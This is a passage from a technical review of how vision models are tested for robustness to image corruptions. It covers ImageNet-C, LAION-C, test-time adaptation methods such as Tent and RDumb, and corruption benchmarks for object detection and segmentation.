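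To check the third rule, they trained ResNet-18 networks on five broad ImageNet categories, such as birds and dogs, adding one corruption to each network's training images. Their robustness score is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

| Networks | Score on three noises | Score on four blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Trained on one of the noises | 0.96 to 0.99 | |
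| Trained on one of the blurs | | 0.89 to 0.99 |

Training on any one noise protected the network against all three, and training on any one blur did nearly the same for the blurs. Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no transfer between two noises, but their noise was far stronger. These results suggest that protection does transfer between milder noises, at least when the network only has to tell five categories apart. A method that protects against one noise can therefore improve scores on three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types.

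Laugros and colleagues kept one noise, one blur, contrast, brightness, colour changes, striped interference, occlusion, translation, rotation and vertical flips in their list. They dropped JPEG compression because the ordinary network retained more than 97% of its accuracy under it. That result depends on the compression strength and on the task being easy. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary ResNet-50 from 2019 retains only about 70% of its accuracy under JPEG compression.

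The objection about occlusion has held up best. In the same researchers' later work on overlap between corruptions, three of four published robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on images with a square region hidden. Translation and rotation are harder to add to the test fairly, since nearly every training recipe shifts the object through random cropping and AugMix rotates its images. ImageNet-P already includes both. ImageNet-C-bar only partly fills the gap, as its checkerboard corruption hides parts of the image but none of its corruptions shift or rotate the whole image. The later work also found that noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap with one another, which corrected the 2019 finding that only noises and blurs overlap among themselves.

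Overlap also undermines a common test on unseen corruptions. The 2025 study BIRD trains on the 15 types and treats the four extra types from Hendrycks and Dietterich as unseen. One of the four is speckle noise. In the 2019 experiment, a network trained on Gaussian noise scored 0.98 on it, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on speckle noise. Gaussian blur, another of the four, is nearly the same as defocus blur. At least half of the unseen types are therefore close copies of training types, so a good score on the four is weak evidence of how a classifier handles new corruptions.

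A stricter test would leave out a whole family of corruptions, such as every kind of noise, or use the dissimilar types in ImageNet-C-bar. Gains can then be very small, as in Mu and Gilmer's leave-one-out test on digits.

### Real photographs

All of these tests apply corruptions by computer. Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs or neighbouring frames of a video. They counted a model as robust only if it was more accurate than its score on ordinary images would predict. By this standard, robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

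The results of Vaish and colleagues show the same pattern on ImageNetV2. Their 11 ResNet-50s range from 39.2% to 53.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, but all are 4.3 to 5.6 points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original validation images. The network with the best ImageNet-C score loses 4.7 points, and the ordinary ResNet-50 loses 4.8.

However, these photographs are not especially blurred, foggy or noisy. Most of the difficulty presumably comes from the choice of objects, backgrounds and viewpoints, and training against noise or blur probably wouldn't help with that. The finding is a good reason not to treat an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness, but it doesn't show how classifiers perform on real photographs with one of the 15 corruptions.

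Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether gains on synthetic blur carry to real photographs in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the 2020 paper that introduced DeepAugment. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and compared classifiers' results on them with results on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs. Modas and colleagues summarise the result as showing that improvements on the synthetic corruptions generalise to real images. The test covers only blur, and its sample is small. With 1,000 photographs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the test can confirm a large gain but cannot reliably rank methods a point or two apart.

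The two findings are compatible if gains carry over only to images that resemble the training edits or the synthetic corruptions. Mintun and colleagues support this explanation with their distance measure. A photograph taken with a shaking camera looks much like ImageNet-C's motion blur, but a photograph of a dog in an unusual pose resembles none of the 15 corruption types. Nobody seems to have measured these distances for a large set of real degraded photographs, so the explanation is plausible but largely untested outside synthetic images.

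Newer evidence on weather is less encouraging than the result on blur. *Suppress and Diversify* tested six networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using synthetically corrupted scenes and ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. The score, from 0 to 100, is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions.

| Network | Gain on synthetic corruptions | Gain on real bad conditions |
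|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| PSPNet | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Mask2Former | 6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| GCNet | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The average gain was 4.1 points on images with synthetic corruptions and 0.9 on real photographs. Mask2Former gained the most on the synthetic corruptions but lost slightly on the real photographs. Only GCNet gained as much on the real photographs as on the synthetic corruptions.

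Real bad weather also differs from the synthetic kind, which could explain the smaller gains. The 15 types include fog and snow but have no direct counterpart for rain or darkness. Even on real fog and snow, the average gains were only 1.4 and 1.1 points, about a third of the synthetic gain.

The evidence on camera effects concerns individual images rather than training methods. Wei and colleagues' ranking of risky images worked on photographs of screens and prints. Synthetic corruptions can thus help identify fragile predictions even where they poorly predict how much a new training method will help.

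## Models exposed to the corruptions by web-scale training or test-time adaptation

An ImageNet-C score measures how well a classifier handles unfamiliar types of image damage only if it has not already seen the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich could assume this in 2019 because they tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. Many current models train on hundreds of millions of web images, including many that are noisy, blurred or heavily compressed. Researchers also use test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network on the corrupted test images without using their labels.

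### Corrupted images on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer presents unfamiliar corruptions to models trained on web data. Their example is LAION, a series of public collections of captioned web images, the largest of which has more than five billion image-caption pairs. They searched it for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images resembling the noise, blur, weather and digital types.

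They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between image sets, using features from a network trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images to captions. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, Li and colleagues' new test set of more artificial distortions.

Scores on ImageNet-C have also begun to saturate, bunching together so that they no longer separate the models well. In the same study, the average accuracy of large recent models stayed close to or above 60% as severity rose, whereas the 2019 ResNet-50 averaged 39%. The newer models may handle unfamiliar images better, or their training data may have included the corruptions.

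### The LAION-C test

Li and colleagues wanted distortions so artificial that they would be rare even among billions of web images. They chose six, each at five strengths.

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a picture of similar average colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | moves random regions sideways, separates the colours and adds horizontal lines | 4 regions | 20 regions |
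| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | covers it with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on 16-pixel patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | lightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | by 50 of 255 levels | by 150 to 255 levels |

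(The paper's text gives the mosaic settings as the number of tiles per side. But accuracy falls as the setting rises, so they must be tile widths in pixels, as the heading of its table implies.)

The test uses 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 for each of 16 broad categories such as bird, boat and tool. Applying six distortions at five strengths to each photograph gives 131,040 images. The broad categories allowed 58 vision models to be compared with people, who could not be expected to know ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

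Nineteen students classified 600 distorted images each. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Good results earned a small payment. The practice images had other distortions, so nobody could get used to the test distortions in advance. But in the main experiment each distortion lasted for 300 images, which gave people some chance to adapt.

The table compares people with the 18 models whose scores the paper lists in full. The last two columns show one large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion LAION images, before and after fine-tuning on the six distortions. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 6%.

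| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Large transformer | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

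The fine-tuning tested whether the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. The transformer trained on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions, and its large gains show that the images do. The network may well have learned clues that people would never use, and its score doesn't measure robustness, since it trained on the test distortions. The rows for geometric shapes and stickers in the table above are less reliable because they contradict the paper's breakdown by strength, which implies about 12% for geometric shapes before fine-tuning instead of 64.4%.

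The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best people. Earlier studies, such as the noise experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, had found that people did much better than models. The models' lead here comes almost entirely from the three distortions that hide parts of the object or change the lighting. On the other three (mosaics, vertical lines and glitches), the best person and the best model scored within about four points of each other.

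Hidden objects may favour the models for a reason that has little to do with recognising objects. At the highest strength, shapes cover 93% of the object and stickers 92%, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the remaining scraps of background. Their measure of agreement, called error consistency, fits this suspicion. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, it is

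$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38. Between models and people, $\kappa$ was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, no higher than in studies of older models. The newer models therefore get more images right, but their mistakes are no more human-like.

### Exposure or better generalisation

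Li and colleagues take low accuracy on LAION-C as further evidence that its distortions are new to the models. That inference is weak because they made the test hard on purpose. They dropped simpler distortions that models handled well in early trials, and raised the strengths until either people or a mid-sized transformer did no better than guessing. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, without either set of corruptions, got 19.9% on LAION-C. The 2019 ResNet-50 did about twice as well on ImageNet-C, despite choosing among 1,000 categories instead of 16. LAION-C is therefore harder regardless of what a model was trained on. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem in ImageNet-C-bar by selecting corruptions for their distance from those in ImageNet-C while holding difficulty constant.

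The FID has a similar weakness, since harsher damage probably moves an image's features further from those of ordinary pictures. It also compares whole collections, so it could miss the tiny share of similar training images that Mintun and colleagues found is enough to make a network robust. If one LAION image in 100,000 were a photo mosaic or a piece of glitch art, two billion images would include 20,000 examples. Such pictures exist online, and Li and colleagues adapted their glitch effect from a public program.

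The search and the FID are good evidence that web-trained models have been exposed to ImageNet-C's corruptions, but they don't show that this exposure caused the higher scores. Testing that would require training the same network with and without the degraded web images, which Li and colleagues did not do.

Some results suggest that exposure is at most part of the explanation. In the 2021 comparison, a ResNeXt-101 first trained on web images kept over 90% of its ImageNet-C gain on ImageNet-C-bar, whose sine waves and checkerboards are presumably much rarer online than blur. Models also tend to rank similarly on ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Across 40 models, Kendall's tau was 0.66, so about 83 of every 100 pairs came in the same order on both. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected images.

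The amount of training data also explains less of a model's robustness than one might expect. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, by the share of their correct answers they lost when images were altered. Averaged over six groups of alterations, including ImageNet-C, each tenfold increase in training images went with a loss 3.2 points lower, and each tenfold increase in model size with a loss 13.4 points lower. A version of DINOv2, which learns without labels from a curated collection, had the lowest loss, 10.3%. The strongest models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close to that figure but did not match it.

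These figures don't rule out exposure, because a network may learn nearly as much from a few thousand blurred pictures as from a few million. Larger models also tended to have larger training sets, so the effects of model size and training data are hard to separate. But if unfiltered web images were the main source of robustness, one would expect the models trained on the most of them to be clearly ahead.

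### Multimodal models

Li and colleagues also tested two 2024 models that accept both text and images, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of LAION-C, above the average person but below the best people. On the sticker images, they usually erred by describing the stickers instead of the picture underneath.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models of this kind on two sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. It applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures, most at three strengths, for 133 settings in all. On MMBench, the more visual set, nine of the models answered between 85% and 91% of the questions correctly with clean images. Their scores imply that each lost only 1.7 to 3.5 points on average over the 133 settings.

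A few corruptions lowered scores far more than average. The models often handled strong noise and compression well, but enlarging the image by resampling or distorting it elastically lowered scores by up to 34 points. Glass blur at its lowest strength lowered them by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for severe darkening. Noise and compression are presumably much more common online than frosted glass or elastic warps, so exposure during training may explain the difference. However, Saxena and colleagues did not measure how common each type is in the training data, and they attribute the pattern to weak handling of spatial changes.

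Some losses may also come from the questions. Turning pictures upside down hurt accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at their highest strength, but it can also change the right answer to a question about position. Models can sometimes answer without looking at the image, too, which makes the effect of corruption harder to measure. Saxena and colleagues therefore removed the images and found that accuracy fell by 44 to 51 points on MMBench, but by only 7 to 17 on their second set, which relies more on reasoning. One model scored slightly higher on the second set with corrupted images than with clean ones, probably by chance, given the sample of 532 questions.

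*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also adapts the ImageNet-C corruptions into a fixed test for multimodal models, grouped by corruption family. Neither study compares models trained with and without degraded images.

### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation exposes a network to the corruption during the test instead of before it. The simplest version changes only the averages that batch normalisation uses. These layers subtract a mean from each feature map and divide by a standard deviation, both estimated from clean training images. Fog or noise shifts the feature maps, so the stored values no longer fit. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replace them as follows:

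1. Collect $n$ test images with the same corruption and severity.
2. In each normalisation layer, compute the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ of every feature map over these images.
3. Combine them with the training values $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, which count as much as $N$ images would. The test images then have the weight $w=n/(N+n)$, and the combined values are

$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2.$$

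4. Classify the images with the combined values.

Suppose a feature map has a mean of 1 in training and 4 on eight foggy photographs. With $N=16$, the weight $w$ is $8/24$, or one third, and the combined mean is $\frac23\times1+\frac13\times4=2$. A larger $N$ limits the effect of poor estimates from a few images, and setting $N=0$ removes the training values from the calculation.

The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE) of ResNet-50 networks. In the last column, the statistics come from thousands of images of each corruption and severity.

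| Training | No adaptation | 8 images | Thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

An ordinary network with adapted statistics thus does better than an AugMix network without them, although its weights are unchanged. Adapting on even a single image lowered the ordinary network's mCE to 71.4. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* independently found that adapting on about 32 images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%, close to the 50.7% that Schneider and colleagues reached with full adaptation. The network's features therefore retain much of the information needed to classify corrupted images, but the wrong statistics keep the network from using it.

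Adaptation depends on having a group of images with the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruption types and severities together, adaptation barely changed a ResNet-50's error (61.1% before, 60.9% after). Adapted scores are therefore more relevant to a car in a snowstorm or a hospital with one faulty scanner, which produce long runs of similarly degraded images, than to a service that receives photographs from many phones. Schneider and colleagues propose reporting adapted scores beside the usual ones, which is better than replacing them.

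They also found that adaptation no longer helped after training on a large set of web images. Adaptation improved the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same design first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, mCE went from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it worsened from 45.7 to 47.3. One plausible reason is that training on the Instagram pictures had already led the network to produce similar feature statistics for clean and degraded images. The result fits the exposure argument, but the network may instead have become more robust in some other way.

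### Tent: adapting by becoming more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go further and change some of the network's weights during the test. After the normalisation step, each feature map also passes through a learned scale and shift. Tent adjusts only these, which make up less than 1% of the weights:

1. Discard the stored training statistics.
2. Take a batch of 64 test images, compute the statistics from the batch and classify the images.
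3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With $p_k$ as the probability of category $k$, it is $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$.
4. Change the scales and shifts by one small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy.
5. Use the adjusted network on the next batch.

With two categories, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Entropy doesn't depend on the correct label, so a confident wrong prediction can have the same low entropy as a confident correct one. Tent works because predictions with lower entropy are right more often, even on corrupted images. If it adapted to one image alone, it could push that image's top category towards 100%. Sharing the adjustments across a batch makes this harder.

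On ImageNet-C, averaged over all five severities, Tent reached an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for batch statistics alone and 51.7% for AugMix without adaptation. Classifying the images again after a full pass of adaptation lowered Tent's error to 42.3%. Adversarial noise training beat Tent only on the noise types, which resemble the images used in that training.

The extra confidence is a problem if anyone relies on it. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured calibration error as Tent adapted to the Gaussian noise images of CIFAR-10-C. The error tripled, even though the type of corruption never changed.

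### Severity 5 and longer tests

Many adaptation studies report results only at severity 5. Wang and colleagues did so for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) did so for ImageNet-C. Later papers often follow earlier ones in this. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024), for example, takes its protocol, including the severity, from the 2022 paper by Qin Wang and others that introduced the CoTTA method. Testing one severity also requires only a fifth of the images, which probably helps explain the practice.

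Adaptation has the most room to help at severity 5, where adapting batch statistics raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 31.5%, a relative gain of 75%. Over all severities, Schneider and colleagues reported a rise from 39.2% to 50.7%, a relative gain of 29%. A severity-5 score also leaves out mild corruptions, where a network's accuracy can fall further if adaptation goes wrong.

The usual test of continual adaptation, in which the network keeps its changes from one corruption to the next, places the severity-5 images of all 15 types in a row. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, show that this sequence of 750,000 images is too short to reveal some failures. They say that a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network. Their longer test, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), has 7.5 million images per run:

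1. Apply two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image, one after the other, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. Measure an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for every combination, to learn how hard each one is.
3. Start with one corruption, then weaken it and strengthen the other in small steps, choosing steps that keep the ResNet-50's accuracy near a target.
4. When the first corruption has gone, repeat the process with the next one.

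The targets were 34%, 17% and 2% for the easy, medium and hard versions. Measuring the difficulty of all the combinations took more than 463 million corrupted images. Because difficulty is held steady, a fall in accuracy over time must come from the adaptation, not from harder images.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50. ETA adapts only to confident predictions that differ from earlier ones, and EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights. CoTTA learns from the predictions of a second copy of the network and restores a few original weights at every step. RDumb, the baseline by Press and colleagues, adapts as ETA does but resets the network completely every 1,000 batches.

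| Method | 15 types in a row, severity 5 | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

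ETA looked like the best of the earlier methods on the short sequence, but it misclassified almost every image on medium CCC. Adapting only the batch statistics never caused a collapse, probably because they are computed from the current batch alone, so errors don't carry over. EATA was the only earlier weight-changing method that stayed more accurate than the unadapted ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, however, its accuracy on medium CCC was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

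Later studies also treat long-run failure as a problem, but they debate how to use resets. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also considers the standard tests unsuitable for judging long-term stability. Besides CCC, it uses a sequence, repeated 20 times, of the four ImageNet-C corruptions on which the unadapted network is less than 10% accurate. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds the same long-run failures on artworks and other shifts besides corruptions. It criticizes resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one and a single fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case.

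*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the network when its predictions drift instead of at fixed times, and reports gains of two to three points over RDumb on medium CCC. Each run used one million images, so the results are weaker evidence about very long use than the original runs of 7.5 million.

### Choosing the settings

Adaptation adds settings such as the learning rate (the size of each change), the number of passes and the time between resets. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* found that the result depends crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes for every model and method it studied. In real use the incoming images have no labels, so nobody can check which settings work. A researcher who tries several settings on the 15 test corruptions and reports the best result has used the test labels, even if the adaptation itself did not.

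*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared settings chosen using the labels of the test images, which give a method's best possible score, with settings chosen on ImageNet-C and then reused. With the reused settings, EATA's average score across the paper's tests fell from 50.9% to 46.2%, moving it from second to fifth of seven methods. SAR, another method designed to prevent collapse, fell from 49.0% to 45.0%. Tent lost only 0.3 points and rose from sixth to third, so the choice of settings can change which method appears better.

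Choosing settings by the lowest entropy needs no labels, but it left Tent at 16.4% accuracy and EATA at 13.5%. A collapsed network can be very confident, so this rule probably favours the settings that cause collapse. When the study made the test sequences ten times longer, SAR and EATA did poorly with settings tuned on the standard ImageNet-C test.

Tuning on separate corruption types is a partial remedy. Schneider and colleagues chose $N$ on the four extra types, and Press and colleagues chose their reset interval the same way. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) divides all 19 types into nine for tuning and ten for testing, and fixes one group of settings per method before testing. The four extra types are too close to the test corruptions to be a strong check, so *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* gives sounder advice in recommending tuning on them and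 then testing on different datasets.

The best setting for one dataset may not be the best for another. *SITA* (2021), which adapts to one image at a time, has a setting for how much weight to give the training statistics. On the four extra corruption types, the best value was 0.9 for ImageNet-C and 0.7 for CIFAR-10-C.

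## Corruption tests for object detection and segmentation

Object detectors and segmentation networks locate objects in an image as well as identify them. The standard detectors tested in 2019 lost about half their score on corrupted copies of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and about two thirds on corrupted street scenes. Most tests for these tasks reuse ImageNet-C's corruption types, so training methods can overfit to them, as they can in classification. Few researchers have tested other corruptions or real bad weather, and those who did found uneven gains.

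### Scoring boxes and pixels

A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a category and a confidence. Testers compare a predicted box $A$ with the true box $B$ by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose the predicted and true boxes are both 100 pixels square, and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

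Average precision (AP) scores a detector's whole list of boxes for a category, ranked from most to least confident. In its simplest form, it uses the share of boxes that are right, up to and including each correct box. AP is the mean of these shares over all true objects, with 0 for any object the detector missed. If a category has two objects and the first three boxes are right, wrong and right, AP is $(1+2/3)/2=0.83$. The final score averages AP over the categories.

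The tests differ in how exact a box must be. On Pascal VOC, an older collection of photographs, a box needs an IoU of at least 50%. COCO averages AP over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%, and the box in the example passes only four of them. Scores on the two collections are therefore not comparable.

Semantic segmentation assigns a category, such as road or person, to every pixel. The usual score is mean IoU (mIoU), which compares the predicted and true pixels of each category and averages over the categories, so poles count as much as roads even though they cover fewer pixels.

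### Corrupting larger pictures with local labels

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types at all five severities to the standard test images of three datasets. This produced Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C (street scenes). COCO-C has 375,000 images.

ImageNet-C's code assumes square colour images of fixed sizes. Michaelis and colleagues rewrote it to accept images of any shape and greyscale photographs, which make up 2 to 3% of Pascal VOC and COCO. They also enlarged the frost pictures to fit and replaced the external program that produced motion blur.

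The effect of a severity level depends on image size. A blur radius of ten pixels is 4.5% of the width of a standard ImageNet image but only 0.5% of the width of a Cityscapes image, which is 2,048 pixels across. Unless the corruption settings scale with image size, the same severity does less damage to large objects.

In heavy snow, a classifier needs only enough evidence to name one main object, but a detector has to find every pedestrian, including small, distant ones that a single snowflake can hide. A pedestrian stays in the true labels even when completely hidden.

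Elastic transformation also causes a problem because it bends the outlines that the labels describe. Michaelis and colleagues include it among their 15 corruption types and do not describe adjusting the boxes to match. A two-pixel shift hardly matters for a large box, but it lowers the IoU of a 20-pixel-wide box to 0.82, below COCO's strictest thresholds. In segmentation, the shift affects the pixels along every boundary.

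In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) replaced elastic transformation with a lens distortion, which they applied to both the image and its label map.

### What standard detectors lose

Michaelis and colleagues average the ordinary score of each collection over the corruptions to get the mean performance under corruption (mPC). With $P_{c,s}$ as the score on type $c$ at severity $s$,

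$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac15\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Higher is better for both scores, and neither uses a reference model such as AlexNet. The relative version, rPC, is the share of its clean score that a detector keeps under corruption, whereas relative mCE compares the points lost.

The table gives some of the results. The backbone is the network that extracts features from the image, and the head is the rest of the detector, which turns those features into boxes.

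| Collection | Detector | Backbone | Clean | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60.4% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| COCO | Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| COCO | RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
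| COCO | Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33.4% |

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a detector becomes more robust with a better backbone but not with a better head. Cascade Mask R-CNN and the larger Faster R-CNN support this, since they score almost the same on clean images but the one with the stronger backbone scores 2.7 points higher on corrupted images.

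The rPC exaggerates some of the differences between detectors, though. Hybrid Task Cascade and the basic Faster R-CNN both lose about 18 points, but Hybrid Task Cascade keeps 64.7% of its score and Faster R-CNN 50.2%, because Hybrid Task Cascade starts from a higher score. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC, which avoids choosing between points lost and the share of the score kept.

How much a corruption changes pixel values is a poor guide to how much it harms detection. On Pascal-C, the detector tended to keep slightly more of its score on corruptions that changed pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness change nearly every pixel but leave local structure intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels and does great damage.

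Newer detectors still lose a lot of accuracy on corrupted images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares four recent detectors from the YOLO and RT-DETR families on COCO images with mixed corruptions, and all four get worse at a similar rate as severity rises. Corruption also lowers the accuracy of open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a text prompt names. In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024), the score of one such detector, OWL-ViT, fell from 40.0 to 12.6 as pixelation rose from severity 1 to 5.

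### Training detectors on repainted images

Michaelis and colleagues repainted the detection photographs in the style of random paintings, as Geirhos and colleagues had done with ImageNet, and trained Faster R-CNN on them.

| Training images | Pascal clean | Pascal-C | COCO clean | COCO-C | Cityscapes clean | Cityscapes-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
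| Repainted | 68.0 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Training on both sets raised the corrupted scores by 16%, 12% and 41%, and clean performance barely fell except on COCO. Training on repainted images alone gave much worse results on clean images, and on COCO it lowered even the corrupted score.

A simpler option is to start from a backbone trained on Stylized-ImageNet and then train the detector on ordinary photographs. With an older version of Faster R-CNN, this raised the score on corrupted images by up to 4.9 points on Pascal-C and 0.7 on COCO-C, compared with 7.6 and 2.2 for repainting the detection images themselves. *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020) applies the same idea to segmentation, aiming to strengthen shape bias. The edge-map experiments by Mummadi and colleagues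 suggest that varied styles matter more than shape bias, at least for classifiers.

### Corrupted scenes for segmentation

Kamann and Rother tested segmentation networks on almost 400,000 corrupted images from Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 categories. They considered several of ImageNet-C's corruptions unrealistic, so they added noise that is stronger in dark areas, as in real cameras, and a blur that is computed from lens designs and grows towards the edges of the picture. They also added lens distortion, bringing the total to 19 corruption types.

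Their main score is the corruption error with $1-\mathrm{mIoU}$ in place of the error rate and another segmentation network as the reference in place of AlexNet. For noise, they count only the first three severities. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes. Its first three rows are versions of DeepLabv3+ with different backbones.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Camera-like noise | Defocus blur | Lens blur | Snow | Fog |
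|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 | 13.7 | 47.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 30.9 | 56.6 | 74.8 | 12.0 | 55.9 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 76.4 | 18.8 | 64.1 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 5.5 | 29.7 | 58.4 | 80.3 | 12.4 | 67.9 |

Noise makes the predictions almost useless even when its two strongest levels are left out. The more realistic noise and blur do much less harm, although nobody matched their strengths to those of the ImageNet-C versions.

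Kamann and Rother found that robustness usually rose with clean performance within the DeepLabv3+ family, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich had seen little change in relative robustness among classifiers. But GSCNN, the best network on clean images, was the worst on Gaussian noise, and a DeepLabv3+ component designed by automatic search for the highest clean score made the network considerably less robust.

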